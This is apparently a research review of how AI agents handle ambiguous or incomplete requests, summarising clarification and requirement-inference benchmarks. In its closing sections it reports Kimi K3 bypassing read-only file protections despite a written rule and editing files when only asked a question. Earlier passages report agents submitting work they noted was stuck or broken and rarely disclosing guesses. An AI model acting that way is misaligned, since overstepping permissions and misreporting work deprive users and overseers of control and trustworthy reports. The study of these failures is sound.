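| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 6% | 66% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 6% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4% | 94% | 51% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen about nothing, so both did about as well as chance. Stronger encouragement to ask didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached 84% with the middle prompt, and DeepSeek-V2 did best with the weakest, at 69%. The poor results are more worrying because the summaries looked very different from the full issues, while gaps in ordinary requests are often subtler.

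The table is a poor guide to what current models can do, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 Coder are from 2025 and the other four models are from 2024. Work from 2026 tests newer models and separates problems that this experiment combined.

### Which gaps are hardest to notice

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) compared three kinds of unclear request. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of 750 programming problems in three ways. One version omitted the goal, one omitted technical premises such as the sort order, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up".

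GPT-4o solved 89.02% of clarified coding problems on the first attempt but only 8.94% of unclear ones. It did worst on problems with vague terms, solving 6.71%, compared with 9.76% of those with missing goals and 10.37% of those with missing premises. This may be because a missing detail is easier to notice than a vague word, which seems to supply the detail already.

In one test, eleven coding agents were instructed to ask for clarification. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing premises and needed an average of 1.49 turns for each, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64.3% and needed 2.40. GPT5-Coder tended to put related questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder might ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and then ask about the sort order. The test measures how well agents ask when told to, but not whether they would refrain from asking when the request was clear.

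In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) covered both situations by pairing clear data-science tasks with ambiguous versions. In 51 pairs, they obscured which quantity the agent should predict. For instance, one original task was to predict the number of bicycle rentals, stored in a column called "count". For the ambiguous version, they renamed the column "val_1", added a plausible decoy called "val_2", and asked the agent to "predict value".

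Five models predicted the wrong quantity in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous runs. Guessing between two equally plausible columns would produce a similar error rate, so the results are weak evidence about the models' skill at data analysis. The more serious fault was that the models rarely told the user they had guessed. They couldn't ask questions in this setting, but they could have stated their assumption, which they did in at most 4% of their final answers.

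When allowed to ask one question, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the intended column in 96% of runs, up from 55%, and GPT-5.4 did so in 71%, up from 27%. Another model answered truthfully whenever the question concerned the missing information, so the gains are probably larger than they would be with a busy colleague answering.

Stoisser and colleagues also tried to control when the models asked questions. A prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions worked well for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the prediction tasks, where the model asked about 94% of the ambiguous versions and none of the clear ones. But GPT-5.4 asked nothing under the same prompt in another 61 pairs, where the ambiguous version omitted how the work would be scored. A more permissive prompt produced many needless questions. On clear prediction tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style.

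### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent may have to begin a task before it can discover what is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks built around such gaps. Each task has several "blockers", which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information, and there are 1,131 in total. For example, one database task is to count the "quick pit stops", but nothing in the database defines "quick".

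Agents could use a tool to question a simulated person, who answered only questions about something blocking the task. When the researchers gave the models all the missing information at the start, they solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the models had to decide what to ask, they solved only 4% to 24%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% to 39.3% on database tasks and from 69.1% to 9.4% on software tasks.

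These drops are larger than one should expect in everyday work, because the researchers kept only tasks that models could rarely solve without asking, and an agent had to resolve every blocker to pass. The models still had different weaknesses. GPT-5.4 asked about only 22.7% of the blockers in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61.2%, but it often failed to act on its doubts. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as problems of alignment with the task, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

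An agent could find more blockers by asking about everything, so the researchers scored questions in two ways. Precision is the share of questions that concern a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve. Their combined score, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers, and only four of the questions are relevant, each resolving one blocker. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. No model scored above 57.5% in either type of task.

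### Asking early enough

Asking the user a question is worth less after an agent has done hours of work on the wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study by researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers, measures how quickly the value falls. The researchers gave agents correct clarifications at chosen points in long tasks, across 84 task variants and more than 6,000 runs.

Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent was 10% of the way through a task. The share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 78% to about the level without clarification. Information about inputs, such as which data to use, remained useful until about halfway. After that, clarifications of any kind led to worse results than no clarification. Perhaps agents spent their remaining steps undoing earlier work, or combined two incompatible plans.

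Evidence suggests that some gaps appear only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of blockers it found fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions before investigating will therefore miss many important gaps.

But an agent can investigate before committing to a plan. The charity's agent can read the donor records before it writes any letters. If it can't tell whether the letters should thank donors or ask them for another gift, it should ask the user before drafting. If one donor's address is missing, it can continue with the other letters and ask about the address later. The timing experiment supplied clarifications automatically, so it shows when an answer is useful but didn't test whether an agent would recognise the right moment to ask.

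### Training models to ask better questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a small model, to question users before a separate coding agent starts work. They first removed different kinds of information from software issues to see which kinds mattered most. Details of the error, such as its message, had the strongest association with success. Guidance on the implementation came next, although the uncertainty was too large for a firm ranking.

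They then rewarded the model for questions with four properties:

- The request doesn't already contain the answer.
- The question is specific to the issue and doesn't repeat another question.
- The user can answer it.
- It concerns information that is likely to help solve the task.

Each property had equal weight in the final reward, but a set of questions that failed an early check earned nothing for the later checks. This prevented the model from scoring well with questions that were easy to answer only because the user had already given the answer.

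The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete issues, with the same coding agent throughout:

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but the agent received the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 was only three issues, so the two did equally well for practical purposes. CLARITI improved on GPT-5 mainly by asking 41% fewer questions. In an issue about unexpected spaces in a PDF, CLARITI requested screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting system that few people who report a bug would know.

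Without the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved only 24.4% of the issues, barely more than when it asked no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions add unhelpful material to the agent's context.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to decide when to ask questions during a task. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a blocker, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and gained more for the share of blockers it found. Both its questions and its success rate improved. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about recognising missing information. The tests used only 30 unseen tasks of each type, so the result needs confirmation on a larger set.

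### Answering several readings at once

A model can sometimes answer each plausible reading of a request instead of asking the user which one they meant. Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to do this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (November 2025). One request in their tests is to show "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model gives a database query for each reading and labels each query with the reading it answers.

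During training, the model earned more reward on ambiguous questions when it covered more of the valid answers, and less on clear questions when it added unnecessary alternatives. The trained model gave every valid answer to 74.1% of ambiguous database questions and 61.0% of ambiguous questions about a passage of text. Before training, the same model did so for 3.8% and 45.5% when prompted for several interpretations.

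Its answers to the text questions were also more similar to the reference answers than those of a method that asks the user for clarification, with similarity scores of 83.0 and 75.1 respectively. The methods used different underlying models, so this doesn't show that giving several answers is generally better than asking a question.

The trained model often treated clear questions as ambiguous. Only 40.7% of its answers to clear text questions matched the correct one, so users would have had to sort through many spurious alternatives. The method is also limited to about five readings. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may suit more open requests.

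Offering the user several answers works best when each takes little effort to produce and can be discarded without harm. The charity's agent could prepare one donor list for the calendar year and another for the financial year, but it couldn't post both sets of letters and let the charity choose afterwards.

### The burden of constant questions

People often delegate work to avoid making every small decision, so an agent that asks constantly defeats much of the purpose. Its questions also interrupt users' other work, and each may delay that work by more than the minute it takes to answer. Too many questions may also lead users to approve everything, as OpenAI warns, and an important question could then do little good.

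One option is to ask fewer, better questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as models asked more questions, success levelled off and users could answer a smaller share of them. In the earlier Ambig-SWE experiments, the Claude Sonnet models asked about four questions per issue and Qwen3 Coder about six, but Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information as Qwen. The Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. An agent can also combine related questions in one message, as GPT5-Coder did, as long as the message doesn't become a questionnaire.

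When work is quick and reversible, the agent can proceed and state its assumption. With the bar chart, it could write, "I've sorted the bars by amount, but I can put them in date order if you prefer." The charity can read this in a few seconds and loses little if the guess was wrong. The agent has to name the choice it made, since a general warning that the request was unclear would leave the charity to work out what might be wrong.

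This approach is less suitable for the letters, because if the agent mentions the calendar year only after posting them, the charity learns about the mistake too late to prevent it. The agent could state its assumption before it starts and continue unless the charity objects, but silence might only mean that nobody has seen the message. Developers also can't assume that agents will disclose their guesses without prompting, because the models in the data-science tests rarely did.

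### When the user can't answer

Asking works only if the user knows the answer. The rule can account for this with s, the chance that the user's reply will settle the matter:

s × p × C > q

Proceeding with the donor letters without asking wastes 18 minutes on average. If the agent asks a volunteer who has only a one-in-four chance of knowing which year the charity means, the question saves an average of 4.5 minutes but takes 5. The agent should instead ask the fundraising manager or look for last year's mailing instructions.

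The benchmarks largely hide this problem because their simulated users have the relevant information. Real users may be unsure, misremember, or guess confidently, so agents will probably gain less from asking in practice than they do on the benchmarks. Even an informed user doesn't guarantee success. When Sikes and Sreedharan let models question a simulated person who knew all the hidden goals, asking made the models much better at identifying those goals in only some of the five planning domains.

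Rewording a question can help when the user has relevant evidence but doesn't know the technical answer. For example, they may know which version of Python they use but not which would be best, or be able to share an error message without knowing its cause. But no rewording will obtain requirements that even the user doesn't know. The next section covers how a model can infer these.

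## Inferring what the user left out

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, so the user asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But the shop's logs show that when a payment times out, the charge has usually gone through and only the confirmation has failed to arrive. A module that does exactly what the user asked will charge many customers twice.

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this case to illustrate a gap that the user can't fill. The user thinks the payments failed, so if the agent asks whether to charge the customer again after a timeout, the user will probably say yes. The logs contain the evidence that would change their mind, and the agent can read them itself.

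Suppose a customer orders an $80 coat. The payment company takes the $80, but its confirmation never reaches the shop. The literal module requests the charge again, and the customer pays $160. A better module would first check whether the payment company already has a payment for that order. If so, it would mark the order as paid, and if not, it would retry the charge.

### Stated, inferred and true requirements

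Liu and colleagues write the true requirements of a task as a set, R. Each requirement is a test, rᵢ, which gives 1 if the project in its current state, x, passes and 0 if it fails. The outcome is the product of all the tests:

U(x; R) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

One failure therefore makes the outcome 0. In simplified form, the payment task has two requirements: a timed-out order still goes through, and the customer pays once. The literal module meets the first but fails the second, so its outcome is 1 × 0 = 0. Leaving the checkout alone also gives 0, because it fails the first requirement and meets the second.

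The stated requirements are the user's current understanding of R and may be incomplete or wrong. The inferred requirements are the agent's estimate of R, which starts from the instruction and can change as the agent learns more. An agent that executes an instruction literally never extends its estimate beyond what the user has stated. Liu and colleagues call an agent "outcome aligned" if it meets every true requirement while the user's understanding is still incomplete.

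The user or the agent can discover a requirement that the original instruction left out. The user may see a consequence of the delivered work, such as a customer's complaint about a double charge, and send a new instruction. Or the agent may find the requirement by reading files and running experiments before it delivers anything. In the payment case, waiting for the user to notice costs customers money before anyone learns what the module should have done.

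This account assumes that the project determines the true requirements before the work begins. That is reasonable for double charging, because almost any shop owner would object to it. It is less reasonable for matters of taste, such as whether to show the customer an apology after a timeout. The agent can't settle that from logs, so it has to find out what the user wants or make a choice and tell the user about it.

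### How often the missing requirement was there to find

Liu and colleagues had annotators read 100 sessions from SWE-chat, averaging about 17 user turns each. In 56% of the sessions, give or take about ten percentage points, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. The annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

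Liu and colleagues summarise the 52% as requirements that agents could have inferred "from the project", but the annotators also counted anything that had already appeared in the session, including errors and results from the agent's own work. Some of these requirements may therefore have been impossible to discover at the start. The annotators also knew what the user went on to ask for, and requirements often look more predictable in hindsight. For the other 48%, the agent would have needed input from the user.

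### What TiGanEval measures

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TiGanEval, to test whether agents can find such requirements. It has 40 software engineering tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. Claude Opus 5 drafted the tasks, and human experts then ran agents on them and fixed the faults they found. The user's first message covers none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can find the rest from the project's code, records or behaviour.

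Each model worked under three conditions. In the full condition, the first message stated all five requirements. In the partial condition, it contained only what the user understood, and the agent had instructions to treat the user's messages as evidence and investigate. In the literal condition, the agent received the same incomplete message but had instructions not to infer further requirements from the project's documents, records or failures.

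The table shows the share of tasks in which eight frontier models met all five requirements.

| Model | Literal, first delivery | Partial, first delivery | Partial, by the fourth delivery | Full, first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |
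| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |

GPT-5.6-Sol completed 41 of the 64 tasks (64.1%) with the full message but only 7 (10.9%) on its first delivery with the partial one, a drop of 53 percentage points. The other models fell by between 53 and 67 points. The models could do most of the work when someone wrote down every requirement, so a lack of coding skill doesn't explain the drop.

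A task counts only if the agent meets all five requirements, so missing one is enough to fail. The share of individual requirements that GPT-5.6-Sol met fell less steeply, from 88.8% to 48.8%. Across the eight models, this share fell by 23 to 43 percentage points. The agents inferred some of what they needed but rarely all of it.

Permission to investigate clearly helped the models, which met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first delivery in the partial condition than in the literal one. But the literal condition is an extreme control, since few developers would forbid an agent to learn from a failed test. The difference therefore measures what inference contributes, not how much an ordinary product would gain from a new prompt.

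The models did worse on research tasks than on software tasks even with full information, and a partial message also reduced their performance more on research tasks. With the partial message, they met 56% to 81% as many requirements as with the full one on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% as many on research tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that an omitted software requirement tends to have a visible effect when the agent runs the program. An omitted research requirement may concern a control or the range of conditions to study, and ignoring it doesn't cause a crash.

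### How far the built-in clues carry over

TiGanEval's designers removed direct statements of the rules but kept enough evidence to settle each required behaviour. Real logs can be out of date or fit two explanations, and an agent should then hold back or ask. The benchmark can't test whether an agent would do so, because its evidence always leads to an answer. It may be harder than real work in another respect, since many real projects do state their rules somewhere.

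GPT-5.6-Terra simulated a user from a prepared description of one problem at a time. When Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of its messages five times each, 96% of the new versions conveyed exactly what the user had observed. This is good evidence that the simulator followed its description. Real users, who have no such description, may report three problems at once, blame the wrong cause, or fail to notice double charges until the end of the month.

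### Why feedback didn't close the gap

If a delivery failed in the partial condition, the simulated user described one visible problem and the agent could try again, up to four deliveries in total. This helped some models a lot. Kimi-K3 rose from 21.9% of tasks to 59.4%, much closer to its 75.0% with full information. GPT-5.6-Sol reached only 29.7%, and no model matched its full-information result.

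An agent makes four deliveries, so it can use only three of the user's reports. The first message always omits at least three requirements, and often four or five, so the agent usually can't rely on feedback alone and has to work out something the user hasn't reported. After the first delivery, none of the eight models met more than 17.6% of its remaining unstated requirements before the user raised them.

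The models also had trouble with problems that the user did report. They fixed 45% of these by the next delivery and another 15% by the one after, but left 40% unfixed in both. In 84% of these unfixed cases, the same model met the requirement when the full message stated it.

In one task, the user reports that a connection stayed open after a program had finished reading a response, and that repeated cases could use up all the connections. The full requirement is that the program close the connection once, whether reading finishes, fails or stops early, never read after closing, and produce an error if it tries to read the same response again. An agent can fix the reported problem without meeting the full requirement. The models' poor response to feedback is therefore partly due to how little the feedback contained, although the project held evidence of the other requirements.

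Another task asks for a nightly check that reports when a service's settings have drifted from the approved ones. GPT-5.6-Luna's first version met one of the five requirements. The user complained that one continuing problem appeared as several records. Luna went back to the project's old records and adopted the project's way of identifying a problem, which fixed the duplication and also met a requirement the user never mentioned. After two more reports from the user, Luna's version met all five requirements.

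GPT-5.6-Sol met two requirements at the start of the same task and two at the end. It removed the first symptom of the duplicate records, but the next review revealed another symptom of the same fault. Sol then rechecked its interpretation and twice resubmitted the work unchanged. Luna started worse but found the rule behind the complaint.

### Why planning first didn't help

Liu and colleagues also tested a plan mode on three models. The agent investigated without being able to edit anything, wrote a plan, and then carried it out. On the first delivery, GPT-5.6-Luna completed 3.1% of the tasks with or without plan mode. With plan mode, Kimi-K3 fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25.0% to 21.9%.

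Those two falls amount to only three tasks and two tasks, so they might be chance. The share of individual requirements met is stronger evidence of harm. It fell by 13.5 points for Kimi-K3 and 11.3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, though it rose by 4.3 for Luna. The agents often stopped exploring too soon, so the second phase carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

Execution started as soon as the agent had written its plan, so nobody reviewed it. The experiment doesn't show whether human approval of plans helps. In the payment case, the user might approve "charge the card again after a timeout" because they share the agent's mistake. A colleague who knows how the payment company handles timeouts would be a better reviewer.

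### What went wrong in 100 failures

Liu and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of 100 failed attempts from the partial condition. The attempts came from twelve models, including four small ones that failed almost every task. The payment examples in the table are invented.

| What went wrong | Share | How it might look in the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used a rule of its own in place of the project's | 25% | It counts any order without a confirmation as unpaid, although the project has its own test for payment |
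| The agent's own test run showed the fault, but it made no repair | 21% | It replays an old order, sees two charges and delivers the module anyway |
| It repaired the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11% | After a complaint about cards, it prevents double charges for cards but not for bank transfers |
| It followed the user's mistaken belief despite the records | 10% | It assumes that a timeout means no payment |
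| It never ran the decisive check | 5% | It never compares timed-out orders with recorded payments |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4% | The check for existing payments blocks genuine retries |
| It broke down, for example by repeating the same command | 24% | It rereads the logs until its budget runs out |

The first five causes account for 72 of the failures, and all involve mishandled evidence. Telling agents to gather more evidence would help with some of these but not most, because in 21 cases the agent had already produced the evidence it needed. In another 25 it preferred its own rule and defended it over several deliveries, which resembles an invented definition of done. The payment mistake, trusting the user's explanation over the records, accounts for only a tenth.

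Breakdowns were mostly a problem for the small models, where they caused 14 of 18 failures. Among the larger models they caused 12%.

### Caught every time or missed every time

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) tested whether an agent that meets an unstated requirement once will do so again. They removed details from 49 short Python problems, such as the order in which to return a list, and wrote hidden tests for those details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 then wrote five solutions to each shortened problem.

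Their intent violation rate is the share of solutions passing the visible test that fail at least one hidden test, averaged over the problems. The rate was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-4.1, but with so few problems the difference could easily be chance.

For 45 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 47 usable problems and 42 of GPT-4.1's 46, either all the qualifying solutions passed the hidden tests or all of them failed at least one. If each of five solutions had independently had a 54.5% chance of failing, only about 7% of problems would have had such uniform results. The claim that models nearly always catch or nearly always miss a hidden intent therefore holds for these problems, but only for each problem as a whole. Many problems have several hidden tests, and five failed solutions may have failed different ones.

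A model can succeed consistently without inferring what the user left out. Both models always returned a number's prime factors in ascending order, as the hidden test required, because the usual method finds them in that order. When the task was to return the unique elements of a list, the same order was required, but none of the qualifying solutions used it.

Some of the hidden rules were also impossible for even a competent colleague to guess. In one problem, the program had to sort a list, but a hidden rule reversed the order when the first and last numbers added up to an even number. In another, it had to swap capital and small letters, but a hidden rule reversed any text that had no letters. The 54.5% and 63.5% therefore show how often a program that passed a visible test left some other expectation unmet, not how often a model misread the request.

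Running a model again is a poor way to check whether it understood the task, because five matching solutions may all rest on the same wrong assumption. Testing for the missing requirement is much more useful, and a developer who finds a gap can close it by stating the requirement.

### The case for doing only what the user asked

When an agent follows instructions literally, the user can predict roughly what it will change and is less likely to discover unwanted work later. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers who want more than the task strictly requires to ask for it rather than rely on Claude to infer it from a vague prompt. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as reading prompts in a "literal and thorough manner" and tells developers to define success criteria and stopping rules.

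The disadvantage is that someone has to write all this down, and the shop's owner can't write a rule about lost confirmations without knowing that confirmations get lost. A literal reading also still requires judgment. A program that returns a list must put it in some order, even if the user never mentioned one. In the settings task, Luna failed every requirement in the literal condition, including the one the user had stated, because the details of that requirement were in the project.

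Adding requirements to a prompt can also make models follow each one less reliably. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Accuracy fell by as much as 19% as they put more requirements into a prompt. They got better results from a method that chose which requirements to state and left out those the model already met.

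But they also found good reason not to rely on a model's guesses. Results for unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as results for stated ones. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, results for 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly double the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. These are older models, but the finding fits with *DevIntent*. A model can be very consistent with a fixed prompt and still behave differently when the prompt or version changes.

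The more serious objection to inference is that an agent may infer permission as well as requirements. Kimi K3 was among the best models at finding unstated requirements in TiGanEval. In Lim and Neo's tests, it was also the model that most often edited files when the user had only asked a question. In another of their tests, the agent needed to change a file that the system had marked as read-only. Without a written rule against bypassing the protection, the three models they tested did so in 87% to 94% of sessions. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions. In one, it acknowledged "a hard constraint from the project" and decided to work around it.

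Only Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra appear in both studies, so this doesn't establish that skill at inference causes overreach. Even if it does, TiGanEval wouldn't detect the overreach. Its score is the share of the five requirements that the work meets, so unrequested changes lower the score only if they break a requirement.

Anthropic lets developers choose how Claude acts when the user's intent is unclear, and offers two opposite sample prompts. One tells Claude to infer the most useful likely action and proceed. The other tells it to give information and recommendations until the user clearly asks for changes. The first might suit a programmer who reviews every edit on a test copy, while the second might suit a shop whose agent can alter the live checkout.

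### Inferring requirements without inferring permission

The payment agent can infer what a good retry module has to do and still leave other decisions to the user, so it doesn't need to choose one of these extremes for the whole task.

| What the user left out | Payment example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that the project's evidence settles | A retry must not charge a customer twice | Build it in, test it and tell the user |
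| An ordinary convention | New code follows the project's naming style | Follow it |
| A rule for an unusual case | What happens if the customer cancels during a timeout | Look for evidence, and ask if there is none |
| A preference that nobody recorded | How many times to retry | Choose a modest number and name it, or ask |
| Permission for another action | Refunding customers who have already paid twice | Suggest it and wait |

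The evidence is strongest for the first row, where models did better when they were allowed to investigate, though they still missed a lot. The evidence for conventions is also fairly good. Yang, Shi and colleagues counted a requirement as guessed if the model met it at least 98% of the time without being told to. By that standard, models guessed 70.7% of format requirements but only 22.9% of requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. Developers should therefore state or test these circumstantial requirements first.

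The evidence that models can infer permission is much weaker. Like Claude Code, other agents overstepped more often when nobody stated the scope. Qu and colleagues found a rise of 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points on every underlying model they could compare across agents. A user who wants an agent to investigate freely should still state which systems it may change. The user should also enforce the important limits with access controls, because Kimi K3 sometimes broke a written rule.

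Context can make good inferences more likely, even when the user doesn't specify everything. Anthropic suggests giving the reason for an instruction, for example that a speech program will read the reply aloud, so that Claude can work out what else the reply needs. The shop's owner could write, "Customers are abandoning orders because the checkout times out. I want those orders to go through without anyone having to contact us." The owner still wouldn't know about the lost confirmations, but an agent that found them in the logs could see that double charges would lead to complaints.

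The agent should then report the requirement it inferred and the evidence for it: "Most timed-out orders in the logs already have a payment, so the module looks for one before charging again." This lets someone who knows the payment system correct any misreading of the logs before the module goes live.
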